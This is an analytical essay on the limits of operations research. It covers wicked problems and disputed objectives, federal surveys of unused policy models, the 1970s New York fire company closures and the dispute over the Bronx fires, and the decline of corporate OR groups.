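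In a hypothetical version of the airport problem, planners must choose between an inland site and a coastal one. The coastal site would add half an hour to each of 10 million journeys a year, or 5 million hours in total. The inland site would expose 40,000 people to loud aircraft noise. A planner who chooses the inland site on these grounds is treating it as more important to save travellers 125 hours than to spare one person a year of noise. Some people will accept that trade-off, and others will object to trading travel time against noise at all. Still others will say that the region needs better trains or higher fares instead of an airport. Once the airport is built, planners can't go back and try the other site under the same conditions.

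### What wickedness is not

Uncertainty is a lack of facts, whereas a problem is wicked if the people involved would still disagree once they had all the relevant facts. Those facts would settle an oil company's questions about where to drill, but the people near the inland airport would still disagree. The two often occur together, and more research may help only with the uncertainty. *Wicked tendencies in policy problems* (2017) examines the debates over climate change, genetically modified foods and hydraulic fracturing, in which scientific knowledge is central, and concludes that more information is unlikely to be enough to resolve such problems.

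A situation is complex if it has many interacting parts, whether or not people disagree about it. Forecasters agree on what a correct forecast is even though the weather is complex, while people can dispute a choice as simple as the one between two fire stations. The Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG, 2026) summarises a framework that rates a problem separately on the complexity of the system and on how far stakeholders diverge in values, knowledge and power. Ackoff's mess is largely about the complexity of the system, although people can disagree about a mess too.

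Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, described ill-structured problems in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, also published in 1973. A well-structured problem has, among other things, a definite test for a solution and a way to represent every possible position and move, as in chess. An ill-structured problem lacks some of these features at the outset. Simon's example was an architect designing a house. The architect divides the job into parts such as layout, structure and heating, remembers how earlier houses were done, and asks the client questions. At any moment the architect is working on a fairly well-structured part, and the whole problem becomes better structured as the work proceeds. This can go very well with one client and one architect. In the fire-station case, by contrast, the analyst who minimises total delay and the analyst who minimises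 the longest response have perfectly well-structured problems with different goals, and more work on either problem will not reconcile the two goals.

A serious failure does not show that a problem was wicked either. In October 1992 the London Ambulance Service brought a £1.5 million computer dispatch system into full use. According to the Open University, the system began to "lose" ambulances almost immediately and locked up altogether nine days after the start, on 4 November, when the service went back to manual methods. Lives were at stake, but there was no need to debate whether a dispatch system should track the locations of ambulances.

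### Why optimisation cannot settle a wicked problem

The argument has four premises:

1. An optimisation model can rank choices only after someone has fixed the options, the constraints and the objective.
2. In a wicked problem, the people with a stake in the result disagree about these, and different reasonable versions put different choices first.
3. More data would not end the disagreement, because people disagree about what matters as well as about what is true.
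4. A result calculated from one version gives no reason to prefer that version to its rivals.

It follows that the calculation does not settle the matter. The person who chose the version settled it, perhaps without noticing.

An optimisation model needs an objective by definition, but different versions of the objective do not always favour different choices. If one airport site is the cheapest, the quietest and the nearest, the choice is the same however people weigh cost against noise. An analyst has to check each case by solving the model under each version, which is one of the best uses of optimisation in a dispute.

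The claim about data is true of only some disagreements. Residents and airlines may disagree about noise because they expect different flight paths, and publishing the paths would end that disagreement. People also change their minds about what matters when they learn what they would have to give up for it.

Giving each version a weight in a larger model does not avoid the last premise, because people then disagree about the weights, as in the fire-station case. That disagreement ends when someone with the authority to settle it decides, by a vote, a statute or a court ruling. If a parliament sets a legal limit on noise, an analyst can reasonably look for the best site within that limit, and people who dislike the limit know whom to blame. Analysts can therefore do much useful work with optimisation before and after the decision about what to optimise, but they cannot use the model as a substitute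 for that decision.

### Objections to the category

Policy experts surveyed for *Are wicked problems really so wicked?* thought that few policy problems, if any, had all ten properties. *Wicked Problems* (2021) argues that the definition is so vague that it covers every social problem or almost none, depending on how strictly it is read. It also calls Rittel and Webber's picture of science crude and false. That seems fair, since scientists also argue about what to measure and when to stop. *Problematizing 'wickedness'* rejects the concept altogether and argues that the policy sciences already had better accounts of public problems.

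These criticisms refute the idea that problems come in two kinds, but they are weaker objections to the individual properties. The survey concludes that the presence or absence of particular properties can still help people understand a problem. For example, knowing that the hospital can reverse its waiting-list rule, but that patients disagree about the rule's aim, is more useful than deciding whether the rule is "wicked".

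The label can also excuse inaction. An official who says that a problem has no solution and no test can present doing nothing as realism and deny that any outcome counts as failure. Rittel and Webber are not wholly to blame for this, since they held planners responsible for the consequences of their actions. Alford and Head (2017), in *Wicked and less wicked problems*, propose progress as a more realistic standard, because demanding a solution means demanding something impossible and perhaps unnecessary. A city can reduce burglaries, for example, without solving crime. ANZSOG warns that seeing all wicked problems as equally wicked has led to a single approach, which is unlikely to treat any particular problem effectively.

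The most direct objection to Ackoff is that splitting a mess into parts often works. Cities run their water, buses and libraries through separate departments, mostly without disaster. This counts against his sweeping claim that the state of the world is largely the fault of people who broke messes into single-discipline problems and treated each independently. *Emergence, reverence, and irrelevance* reproduces the passage in which he makes it.

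The speed humps example shows when splitting a mess into separate problems is safe. If the humps delay each engine by half a minute, closing B adds 200 × 4.5 = 900 minutes, still fewer than the 1,000 from closing A, and the fire department can ignore the roads department. The fire department's separate answer becomes wrong only when the delay exceeds one minute. Simon called systems "nearly decomposable" if the interactions between their parts are weak compared with those within each part, and splitting such systems usually does little harm. Before splitting a mess, an analyst should therefore estimate the interactions between its parts, at least roughly.

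Many practitioners never believed that their models covered everything. *Problems of Quantitative Models in Large Management Information Systems*, a reply to Ackoff, says that operations researchers know about messes and still put models into "large, dynamic, ill-mannered systems", knowing that outside events will disturb the results. This is defensible if the client also knows that they will. West Churchman, who wrote the 1957 textbook with Ackoff, had made this point in a 1967 editorial that reported Rittel's new term, "wicked problem". He argued that an analyst who tames part of a wicked problem does wrong if he lets people think he has tamed all of it.

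### A test for a disputed formulation

A more modest distinction survives these objections, between decisions whose formulation people accept and decisions whose formulation they dispute. The Open University supplies a way to begin, with the observation that people describe a difficulty in much the same terms whatever their perspective, and describe a mess differently. Before any solving starts, an analyst can:

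1. Ask people in different positions, separately, what the problem is, what the options are and what would count as success.
2. If their answers differ, work out which option comes first under each answer. If the same one always does, the difference doesn't affect this decision.
3. If different options come first, ask whether some fact that the analyst could obtain in time would bring people to agree. If so, the trouble is uncertainty, and the next step is to obtain the fact.
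4. If no such fact exists, treat the formulation as disputed. Someone with the authority to choose it should do so openly before the analyst recommends anything.

The effort this deserves depends on how serious a mistake would be. A hospital can settle some arguments about its waiting list by trying a rule for a few months, but the builders of an airport have to do most of their arguing before they build.

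The answers also depend on who gets asked. If the analyst in the fire-station case talks only to the fire department, everyone will probably agree that the aim is to minimise total delay, and the problem will look tame. The families near station B would have given a different answer. But asking more widely also brings in people who expect to lose and so have a reason to dispute the question, and some will do so only to stall the decision. The third step identifies some of them by requiring them to name what would change their minds. It cannot screen out people who sincerely want something else, and the analyst most needs to hear their objections.

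## Public models that went unused or were fought over

Implementation means using an analysis in a decision, as distinct from completing it or getting it technically right. American public bodies paid for hundreds of mathematical models in the 1960s and 1970s, on subjects from king crab fisheries to war in Europe, and many of them disappointed someone. Sometimes officials ignored a sound model, sometimes they relied on a poor one, and sometimes they used a model whose results the people affected refused to accept. Closer contact between analyst and client may get an ignored model used, and outside review may reveal the flaws in a poor one, but neither will end a dispute over what the model's goals should have been.

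By 1977, A. J. Goldman's group at the National Bureau of Standards had spent sixteen years building and evaluating models for federal agencies. Opening a workshop on the subject that year, he said that some models were technically excellent but not useful, that others were excellent and useful but went unused, and that officials could misuse any of them. He said in *Utility and Use of Large-Scale Mathematical Models* (1979) that his group had sometimes served as "pall-bearers to models". Counts of unused models also include poor ones that officials were right not to use. Surveys of the period rarely distinguished these from good models, so they can't show how much good advice went unused.

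### Models on the shelf

In the largest civilian survey, sponsored by the National Science Foundation, Gary Fromm, W. L. Hamilton and D. E. Hamilton identified over 650 models concerned with social decision-making that non-defence agencies had supported. More than 230 project directors and 80 agency monitors answered their postal questionnaires. The median model had 25 equations, and the average one took 17 months to develop. Most cost less than $50,000, but a few expensive ones, including one that cost over $3 million, raised the average to $140,000. The 222 models with cost figures totalled more than $31 million, and Fromm and his colleagues estimated that the whole set cost close to $100 million. Universities had built about 60 per cent of the models, and the agencies and private research organisations about 20 per cent each.

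Over 70 per cent of the directors said their model had a policy purpose. Fromm and his colleagues estimated that at least a third of the models, and perhaps as many as two-thirds, were never used directly on a policy problem. The range is wide because the estimate depended on how use was measured. Some of those models will have helped indirectly, by adding to knowledge of a subject.

They thought the main cause was probably the "distance" between the people who built models and the people who made policy, which is close to Ackoff's diagnosis. The idea for the model had come from its designer in 78 per cent of cases and from a user in only 4 per cent. The gap between intended and actual use was widest for models that designers had thought of themselves. In about three-quarters of cases, nobody outside the project could have set up and run the model from its documentation.

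This evidence is suggestive at best. The patterns were not always statistically significant, and respondents rated lack of data as the greatest constraint. Cause and effect may also be reversed. Agencies used models more when they came with a user manual, but an agency that already intends to use a model has more reason to pay for a manual.

Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), looked more closely at a smaller group in *Ways To Improve Management Of Federally Funded Computerized Models* (1976). Its auditors wrote to 538 organisations in the Pacific Northwest, all of which replied, and learned of 519 models that had cost about $39 million. They examined 57 of the most expensive and found serious problems in 33, mostly because managers had planned badly. One university received $100,000 to model traffic on forest roads. It worked out where to put passing places on single-lane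 roads, which the funding agency seldom built, and nobody used the result. A $577,800 model of forests in a river basin was intended partly for a state agency that owned little land there. A set of fisheries models ran three years late, and an official said the main developer had died and left poorly documented work.

When GAO's auditors asked what had gone wrong, the most common answers were unreliable results, missing data and too little money. These answers also assign blame, to the developer if the results were unreliable and to the user if money was short. The case studies are therefore better evidence of what happened than of why it happened.

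The unused models in GAO's group accounted for about $1.6 million of the $21 million spent, or less than 8 per cent, far below Fromm's estimate of a third to two-thirds. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because GAO's is a share of spending on large models and Fromm's is a share of models of all sizes. But the subjects also differed. Most of GAO's 57 models dealt with aerospace, weapons, water, hydroelectric power or transport. A typical success among those GAO described calculated the least steel an electricity pylon needed to withstand wind and ice. It could cut the cost of a $50,000 pylon by about 10 per cent, so at five pylons to a mile it would repay its $150,000 development cost after six miles of line. Engineers agree on what a pylon is for, but Fromm's modellers often worked on questions where officials had not agreed on what they wanted.

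### Use, review and political demand

Agencies that used national economic models gave a more favourable account of them. GAO's *Uses Of National Economic Models By Federal Agencies* (1979) drew on 51 replies from 19 agencies. Among policy staff, 58 per cent thought the models had a positive impact on decisions, and the rest saw little or none. About half thought their agency underused its models. The share of staff with moderate or major confidence in the forecasts rose from about 70 per cent to 93 per cent once colleagues had adjusted them. However, only 20 of the replies came from policy groups, so the 58 per cent represents about a dozen answers, and each agency chose who would reply.

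For its *Survey To Identify Models Used By Executive Agencies In The Policymaking Process* (1982), GAO asked agencies about the major models they were using, so a model that an agency had abandoned had little chance of appearing. The survey lists 357 models and reports that 82 per cent had been reviewed or evaluated and that there was little difference between their intended and actual use. These findings look even more encouraging, but GAO did not verify the agencies' answers and warned against drawing conclusions from them.

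Defence models had many users. In the early 1970s Garry Brewer and Martin Shubik surveyed the Pentagon's active models, simulations and war games with a questionnaire of some 70 pages. GAO auditors administered it for a congressional committee, and more than 90 per cent of those asked replied. More than half of the models had never been reviewed by anyone outside the group that built and used them. "Scandalous is the only word", Brewer told the 1977 workshop. He said that Paul Bracken and others at the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, had recently found that many models of a land war in northern and central Europe left out the cities. About 70 per cent of the people surveyed favoured a central register of models, but they objected to common standards and outside review. Brewer blamed the modelling profession rather than the politicians who misused its numbers.

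A model that no outsider has reviewed may still be good, but Bracken's finding shows that a serious omission can survive for years in models that people use. A survey that measures success by use would count those models as successes.

Kraemer and King (1986), in *Computer-Based Models for Policy Making*, studied why some models did become a routine part of federal work. They examined a commercial model of the national economy and two closely related simulations of welfare programmes, TRIM and MATH, and found that political demand was the most important reason. When food stamp enrolment rose sharply in 1974 and 1975, critics attacked the programme with figures that the agency running it could not match. The agency then paid for a food stamp version of MATH, although it took two years to train someone to run the model independently. In 1976 a committee of the House of Representatives built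 its own simple model because conservative members said that MATH had a liberal bias. The Congressional Budget Office adopted the same models as the welfare department partly to keep the department honest.

Kraemer and King therefore distinguish policy use, which improves the information available to policymakers, from political use, such as delaying a decision or justifying one already made. A count of how often an agency runs its model includes both. Kraemer and King studied only successful models, so they could not show that unused models had lacked political demand, but they did show that complexity alone need not prevent a model from being used.

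*Why Mathematical Models of Public Policy Issues Often Don't Work* (Andersen, 1981) argues that forecasts from complex models are not admissible as evidence in a political debate because some of their assumptions rest on theory rather than observation. The welfare cases suggest that politicians will use such forecasts anyway, and that their opponents will find another model. This can be healthy if the two sides then compare assumptions, but MATH's critics on the House committee avoided arguing over assumptions by building their own model.

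### A requiem for models of cities

Planning agencies had meanwhile commissioned models of whole urban regions to forecast where people would live, work and travel under different plans. In "Requiem for Large-Scale Models" (*Journal of the American Institute of Planners*, 1973), the planner Douglass Lee declared these models a failure that deserved their neglect, and charged them with seven sins. They tried to reproduce too much of the city at once and to serve too many purposes, yet their results were too coarse for the decisions planners had to make. They needed enormous amounts of data and did not behave as their builders said they did. They had so many interacting parts that nobody could trace an error, and the computer's own procedures added more errors. They also cost too much. San Francisco spent $500,000 on a model for its community renewal programme, then abandoned it because it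 was too expensive to use.

Several of these faults are hard to fix at the same time. A model that divides a region into 100 zones and estimates the journeys from each zone to every zone needs 100 × 100 = 10,000 numbers. If planners find the zones too coarse and ask for 1,000, it needs a million, along with more data and money, and errors become harder to find. Lee advised planners to start from a particular policy problem and build the simplest model that would help with it.

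Two decades later, in 1994, Britton Harris, a pioneer of urban modelling, replied in the same journal that Lee had been mistaken and that his essay had harmed planning. Lee had based a general verdict on early models and computers. His objections to cost and computing errors were bound to weaken as computers improved, and a survey by Michael Wegener that same year described about a dozen working urban models. The claim of harm is harder to assess, because nobody can know what models planners would have built without Lee's essay. It may have discouraged useful research, but it may also have saved other cities from spending $500,000 as San Francisco did.

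A model can also work without being used in decisions. Pack (1983), in *The Failure of Model Use for Policy Analysis in Regional Planning*, returned to what agencies did with urban models after adopting them. In an earlier survey, she had found that planners preferred simple models and used them mainly for forecasting, much less for testing policies. She also pointed out that models often displaced other kinds of analysis. If so, users of a model that contributes little also lose what they would have learned from that other analysis. Te Brömmelstroet, Pelzer and Geertman (2014) were still asking, in the subtitle of *Forty years after Lee's Requiem*, whether the field is "beyond the seven sins".

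### Fire companies in New York

New York's fire department used its models, and people still argue about the results. Alarms in the city more than tripled, from 69,000 in 1956 to 240,000 in 1969. In 1968 the city turned for help to the RAND Corporation, a research organisation best known for its defence work, and the New York City-RAND Institute began to study how the department deployed its companies, the crews that each operate one engine that pumps water or one ladder truck. About half the companies in the Bronx might already be out on calls when the next alarm came in on a summer evening.

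In 1967 the department put a new company, Engine 85, in the same South Bronx firehouse as Engine 82, expecting to halve the older company's workload. A year later Engine 82 was the busiest company in the city and Engine 85 was the second busiest. Alarms had risen, but an early study using RAND's simulation also pointed to the dispatching rules. Dispatchers sent three engines and two ladders to an alarm if that many were free, and one of each if not. The extra company therefore often went to rubbish fires and false alarms as an unneeded second or third engine. The department responded by sending fewer companies at first to some alarms and adding more if necessary.

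To compare whole districts, the analysts predicted response times from the size of an area and the number of companies available in it. Peter Kolesar and Edward Blum of the Institute published the basic relation in 1973:

D = k × √(A / n)

Here D is the average distance from a fire to the nearest free company, A is the area of the district, n is the number of free companies, and k is a constant that depends on the street pattern and how the companies are spread out. Suppose a district has 18 companies and half are out on calls. Closing one leaves eight free instead of nine, so the average distance rises by √(9/8) − 1, or about 6 per cent. An analyst who forgot about the busy companies would compare 17 with 18 and predict a rise of only 3 per cent. Even the correct figure is an average, and the nearest engine may now be several times as far from a family beside the closed firehouse while most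 of the district is unaffected.

In November 1974, during a budget crisis, Fire Commissioner John O'Hagan ordered the closure of eight fire companies. *Memorandum Decision* (Cannella, 1974) quotes his sworn statement describing the method. The department sorted the city into 21 regions with seven types of fire hazard. It then used an allocation model, developed with the RAND Institute, to find areas where the average response time was much lower than in similar areas. Within those areas it chose companies whose neighbours could cover for them, after calculating the effect on distances, response times and workload. *Why the Bronx Burned in the 1970s*, in a passage apparently by the journalist Joe Flood, adds that senior officers reviewed the list and removed companies whose importance the data had missed, such as one near a large hospital. O'Hagan still had to sign an order before any company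 closed, whereas some automated decisions now take effect without that step.

Opponents of the closures sued the mayor and the commissioner in *Towns v. Beame* (1974). Their witnesses said that racial minorities made up 90 to 99 per cent of residents in seven of the eight areas. The judge, John Cannella, doubted that this was true of more than five areas, but assumed it was true of all seven. After a two-day hearing, he ruled for the city on 13 December, the day before the closures, because it had chosen the companies using "neutral, non-racial, scientific and empirical data". Some of the census material reached his chambers at two o'clock on the afternoon of the ruling.

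Cannella was deciding whether the city had discriminated by race, and he said he had no business second-guessing the wisdom of the cuts. The opponents therefore could not dispute the objective itself in that court, and the closures had been announced only 17 days before they were due. Comparing average response times among similar areas is one reasonable way to judge fairness, but a neighbourhood with far more fires might prefer to compare the risk of losing a home. That standard would very probably have changed which companies were chosen for closure, just as the choice of objective decided which station would close in the earlier example of two fire stations.

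### Did the closures spread the fires?

The most serious charge is that the cuts helped burn down parts of the city. *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (Wallace and Wallace, 2017), an extract from a 1998 book by the epidemiologists Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, blames cuts that RAND recommended for an "epidemic of building fires". The Wallaces compare fire to a contagious disease. They argue that when engines arrive late or in small numbers, more fires damage a building so badly that its owner abandons it. Empty buildings catch fire more easily, neighbours leave, and the damage spreads from block to block. Flood's 2010 book, *The Fires*, gives a similar account. According to the summary by its publisher, Penguin Random House, the fires displaced more than 600,000 people "all thanks to" the deliberate withdrawal of fire protection on the basis of RAND's models.

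A model that predicts response times takes the number of fires as given and estimates how quickly engines will reach them. If the Wallaces are right that slower responses cause more fires later, such a model will underestimate the harm from closing a fire company, however accurately it predicts travel times.

Several of the modellers' defenders have replied to the criticism. *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models*, the reply to the Wallaces in *Management Science*, complains that they were repeating old allegations in response to a paper that barely mentioned New York. The longest rebuttal is *"The Fires..." by Joe Flood*, in which Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe, who knew the commissioner, defends him. She argues that RAND supplied tools and was not present when the department made its decisions. She is partly right, since O'Hagan said in a sworn statement that the department chose the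 companies. But the same statement shows that the model determined which areas the department looked at first.

Wolfe is an interested party, but some of her corrections are easy to check. New Politics' *The Fires Next Time*, a review of Flood's book, repeats his claim that one Bronx neighbourhood had 836 buildings in 1970 and nine in 1980. Wolfe points out that the census counted 836 homes there in 1970, not 836 buildings, and that in 1980 it counted 1,009 homes, with 3,376 people living in them. She also shows that the department had moved or reorganised five of twelve companies Flood described as closed, most of the five within three-quarters of a mile.

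Her broader figures are less convincing. She counts ten companies opened in the Bronx between 1965 and 1977 and only five closed. But many of the openings came in the late 1960s and many of the closures in 1972 and 1974, so the totals hide cuts made when fires were near their peak. She also cites a study that found 5.4 deaths per thousand structural fires from 1972 to 1978, against 6.1 from 1958 to 1971. This suggests that the average fire did not become deadlier, but it doesn't address the Wallaces' charge that the cuts increased the number of fires. At those rates, deaths would still have risen from about 290 in the 47,492 structural fires of 1969 to about 307 in the 56,810 of 1976.

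The department's annual reports, which Wolfe reproduces, give these numbers of structural fires:

| Year | Whole city | Bronx |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 47,492 | 10,937 |
| 1975 | 54,957 | 13,738 |
| 1976 | 56,810 | 13,996 |
| 1977 | 50,941 | 12,120 |
| 1978 | 44,670 | 10,054 |

The closures cannot have started the crisis, because alarms were already rising steeply in the 1960s, while the department was adding companies. Deaths in fires peaked at 310 in 1970, before the main cuts. The later record is compatible with the Wallaces' account. Between 1969 and 1976, structural fires rose by 28 per cent in the Bronx and 17 per cent in the rest of the city. Fires then fell quickly, but under the Wallaces' theory they would also have fallen once the worst-affected blocks had little left to burn.

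There were also other causes. Landlords were abandoning buildings, and the Bronx, which had started to lose population in the 1950s, lost nearly 303,000 residents between 1970 and 1980. In 1977 a senior fire officer estimated that 25 to 40 per cent of structural fires were deliberate. The Wallaces reply that proven arson was never more than a small proportion. Both may be right, because marshals did not investigate every fire. Abandonment and departures are also hard to separate from the effect of the cuts, since the Wallaces argue that the cuts helped cause them.

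The Wallaces go further and link the cuts to "planned shrinkage", a policy of withdrawing services from declining neighbourhoods. Roger Starr, the city's housing chief, publicly urged the city to consider such a policy in 1976, after the main closures. His proposal shows that a senior official would have welcomed the result, but it doesn't show that O'Hagan intended it in 1972 or 1974.

Better evidence comes from inside the department. In March 1970 Charles Kirby, the fire chief responsible for the South Bronx, wrote that the companies recently added there would help to absorb "a large part of the expected fire rise" while the city dealt with bad housing and sanitation. He thought the extra companies treated the problem and not its causes. If he was right, removing some of them before the city had dealt with those causes would have made matters worse, though his report doesn't show by how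 much.

Flood tries to measure the effect through the workload of the remaining companies. One Bronx engine company handled 40 per cent more fires in the year after it lost its partner. Wolfe objects that fires were increasing everywhere and that Flood's figures count a burning rubbish bin the same as a burning tenement. A proper test would compare serious fires before and after the closures in neighbourhoods that lost a company and in similar ones that did not. This comparison would still need care, because the department closed companies in areas that already had quick responses, and these may have been densely built places where fires were going to spread anyway.

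On this evidence, the department used the models to choose which companies to close, and the closures probably made an existing crisis worse in some neighbourhoods. Nobody has shown that they caused most of the destruction, and the claim that the fires were "all thanks to" them is wrong. The mayor's administration, not a model, decided that the city should save money on fire protection. The analysts' method then helped the administration present the choice of neighbourhoods as a technical matter.

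## What declined and what did not

New York's fire department was using analysts' models to decide which fire companies to close only four years before Ackoff declared operations research dead. "Decline" could refer to the field's influence over the biggest decisions, the in-house groups that practised it, its name and membership, or the use of optimisation. In-house groups clearly declined, while the use of optimisation grew. Critics regretted the loss of strategic influence, but that influence had mostly been hoped for rather than achieved.

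### Influence on strategic decisions

Showing that OR's influence declined requires evidence that it was once high. The founders certainly expected it to be. William Thomas writes in OR/MS Today that many people after the war imagined OR as a kind of super-profession that would absorb time-and-motion study, cost accounting and market research. In 1945 the crystallographer J. D. Bernal saw wartime OR as the start of an epoch in which people could plan human progress intelligently. Ellis Johnson, head of the US Army's Operations Research Office, suggested in 1951 that the White House should have an OR group to tackle "national political objectives". Thomas concludes that the early proponents largely failed to realise this vision, whatever their individual successes.

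Even during the war, scientists had more success with tactics than with strategy. Bouyssou's *Review of "Operational Research in War and Peace"* (2004), which discusses Maurice Kirby's official history of the British field up to 1970, mentions the scientist Solly Zuckerman, who mostly failed to move Sir Arthur Harris at Bomber Command from the mass bombing of cities to precise attacks on railways and communication centres. After the war, a Committee on Industrial Productivity tried to codify the wartime approach for civilian use, without much success.

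Robert Fildes and John Ranyard's *Success and survival of operational research groups* (1997) reviews British and North American groups in companies and public bodies. It finds that many worked mainly on tactical problems despite the founders' intentions, although some made major contributions to strategy. Bryant had judged OR more harshly in 1989, as Jones reports in *A critique of the practice and methodology of operational research* (1993). Bryant thought OR had become "a narrow functional specialism" that dealt mostly with "relatively paltry tactical problems", partly because industrial OR had not lived up to its promises and partly because people had lost faith in rational, controlling management.

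Nobody seems to have measured how often company boards followed analysts' advice in 1955 or in 1975, so the size of any decline in the analysts' influence is unknown. Much of the decline consisted of the field falling short of its ambitions, which Ackoff had shared. Someone who expected operations research to redesign cities will consider it a failure even if it schedules factories well.

### In-house groups

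The decline of in-house groups is much better documented. According to *Internal OR Consulting*, a later article from Fildes and Ranyard's research, about 96 per cent of the largest Fortune 500 companies had OR groups around 1970, and the recessions of the 1970s and 1980s led many to close them. In Britain, Courtaulds, Cadbury, BP and the National Westminster Bank all had groups, but by the mid-1970s there was growing evidence that employers viewed OR less favourably. With groups so common, a few companies probably had one because their competitors did, so some closures were likely even if OR was doing good work.

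The commission that Britain's OR Society set up in 1983 to study practice also described three possible futures for OR, which Pidd summarises. Under "absorption", analysts would move into marketing, finance or logistics and work under other titles, and many central groups would disappear. Under "stability", OR would find a speciality of its own, possibly decision support on early personal computers. Under "continuing change", successful groups would keep finding new work. The commission thought this last future most likely, and expected the balance between in-house groups and outside consultants to stay the same.

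It was wrong about the balance. Within a few years privatisation had broken up or outsourced the large groups in coal, steel and energy, and commercial firms were cutting their head offices. Pidd thinks absorption came closest to what happened.

Further closures led the OR Society to pay for Fildes and Ranyard's study in 1993. They found large groups thriving in British government departments, often still under the OR name, while many central groups elsewhere were closing. Staff from the closing groups moved to operating departments, joined consultancies or lost their jobs. Ormerod's *Beyond internal OR groups* (1998) reports that the total number of practitioners was still fairly stable, because external consulting groups were growing as internal ones declined. Daellenbach and Read's *Success and survival of OR groups* (1998) reports that traditional groups in New Zealand also declined while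 the profession grew.

Dispersing OR groups still did damage. *Death of an OR group* (1997) follows a long-standing group in an energy company. When the group closed, the company redeployed several of its members, but only one of them still worked there two years later.

### The name and the societies

In his presidential address of 2000, Pidd put the membership of the two largest societies at about 3,000 for Britain's OR Society and about 10,000 for INFORMS. Neither had grown significantly in 20 years, although demand for OR skills apparently had. He attributed the demand partly to the same decentralisation that had closed central OR groups, because slimmer organisations relied on models to run their operations and judge their performance. Employers outside government hired OR graduates as business analysts, credit analysts or consultants, and few of those graduates had a reason to join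 an OR society.

Even practitioners were unsure what counted as operations research (OR). One told Jones, who interviewed a small sample for his thesis, that OR is what OR people do, but then admitted that "a lot of what we do isn't really OR".

Both societies are now somewhat larger. The Operational Research Society's *Annual Report* (2024) gives 3,916 members. This is 3.5 per cent fewer than a year earlier because student numbers fell, though full membership rose by 4.4 per cent. INFORMS has more than 12,000 members, but it now describes itself as an association for operations research, AI, analytics and data science, so some of its growth may come from people who would not call their work OR. The Operational Research Society lists among its main risks that OR could look less relevant beside those newer fields.

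Membership was never a good measure of the field, because most OR scientists did not belong to the society, as Burton and Rivett noted in *Survey of Operational Research Groups in Great Britain* (1972). The society's income is a better guide to where the name survives. Over 60 per cent of it comes from academic publishing, and courses for the British government's own OR analysts bring in the vast majority of its training income.

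American employment in operations research appears stable rather than booming. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Operations Research Analysts* reports 112,100 jobs in 2024 and forecasts 21 per cent more by 2034. An earlier edition reported 109,700 jobs in 2018 and forecast 28,100 more by 2028. If the two editions counted the same kinds of job, employment grew by only 2,400 in the first six of those ten years, so the new forecast deserves some scepticism.

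### Optimisation itself

The use of optimisation grew, often without being called operations research. Airlines and railways already relied on it, and Pidd points to automated links between businesses, which were spreading when he wrote and also depend on models.

His best example is dynamic pricing. Suppose an airline can sell a seat today for £100 or keep it for a late-booking traveller who would pay £250. The airline can expect to earn more by keeping the seat if the chance of selling it at the higher fare is above 40 per cent, because 0.4 × 250 = 100. Each extra seat it holds back is less likely to sell at £250, so it should stop holding back seats when that chance falls to 40 per cent. A computer can repeat the calculation whenever someone books.

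A pricing model of this kind rarely goes unused, because its results can go straight into the booking system without a manager having to read a report and agree. It is also highly technocratic. The airline and its specialists decide to maximise revenue, and the passengers supply the data and receive a price. However, passengers can often try another airline, and the company soon learns whether its revenue has risen. A family living beside a closed firehouse had no other fire service to try, and there was no similarly quick check on whether the closure had worked.

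Machine learning has spread optimisation further. A program that predicts late deliveries learns by adjusting its internal numbers to minimise its errors on past deliveries, so it has decision variables and an objective function, as Dantzig's models did. Few people who build such programs think of themselves as operations researchers.

The electricity industry shows how the work moved. Kirby's history gives special attention to OR at the Central Electricity Generating Board, the state-owned body that ran power stations in England and Wales. In 2024 the OR Society gave its medal for the best practical application to a project that used AI to manage the country's electricity reserve. Five of the six winners worked for the Smith Institute, a mathematics consultancy, and the sixth worked for the electricity system's operator.

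These are examples, and nobody has counted the optimisation models in use over the decades. They are also weak evidence about the ordinary analyst's work. The members who spoke to the OR Society's commission in the 1980s seldom used the traditional mathematical techniques, so much of the growth probably happened in automated systems and specialist firms.

### Why the groups closed

Ackoff's critics and admirers have offered several explanations for the closures, and each implies something about which groups should have survived.

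| Explanation | Groups most likely to close | Groups most likely to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Lost contact with clients | Those with dissatisfied clients | Those that worked closely with clients and saw their advice through |
| Privatisation, recession and slimmer head offices | Those in nationalised industries and company headquarters | Those in government departments |
| Cheap computing that spread the skills | Central groups of every kind | Few, though their members would find similar work in other departments |
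| Academic incentives | Those that hired from courses dominated by technique, so more in America than in Britain | Those that hired from practical courses |

The best support for the first explanation is *How OR can survive and prosper* (1998), which examines an American military group of the 1940s and a later civilian group that it considers perhaps the most successful in history. It credits both with attending to the "nitty-gritty of the problem" and with following their recommendations through to implementation. But a study of two successes can't show how many other groups did the same and closed anyway.

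The group in *Death of an OR group* apparently stayed in contact with its clients. Interviews with its members and others in the company confirmed that many clients were satisfied, and the company closed the group mainly for external and organisational reasons. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the lost-contact explanation, in which good relations with clients are enough to prevent closure. It is consistent with a subtler version, in which the satisfied clients were managers of operating departments, while the decision to close the group belonged to executives who no longer saw its work. Ackoff had complained about this kind of displacement away from executives.

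Ranyard and Fildes reached a similar conclusion in *Winners and losers* (1998), a wider comparison of 15 groups that closed and six that continued, based on interviews and questionnaires. They found that external and organisational factors were a major cause of closure, but that some groups could have managed the factors under their own control more vigorously. According to Pidd, the most common failing was that groups did not market their services well inside the organisation. Some may also have trained their staff too little in social, political and consulting skills. Both are partly failures of contact with the rest of the organisation. The study may understate them, because people whose group has closed have an obvious reason to blame outside events.

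Privatisation and smaller head offices fit the British pattern best, since OR groups thrived in government departments and broke up in coal, steel and energy. But privatisation cannot explain the first closures, because employers were already losing interest in OR in the mid-1970s, before the main British privatisations. Nor can it explain why American companies closed their groups, since those companies were not privatised. Recession is a more likely cause of these closures.

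In *Paradigm Change in Operations Research*, Kirby traces the British profession's "crisis of confidence" partly to the end of the long post-war boom and the closure of corporate OR groups that came with it. If he is right, the closures helped to produce the criticism, so the critics' alarm is not independent evidence of why the groups closed. But the need to save money doesn't explain why companies chose to cut OR in particular. The executives who cut it must have thought they could manage without it.

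Cheap computing explains where the work went better than it explains why the groups closed. The number of practitioners held steady and new job titles appeared, as one would expect if the skills were spreading. But government departments also had computers and kept their groups, and the energy company in *Death of an OR group* soon lost nearly all the analysts it had redeployed.

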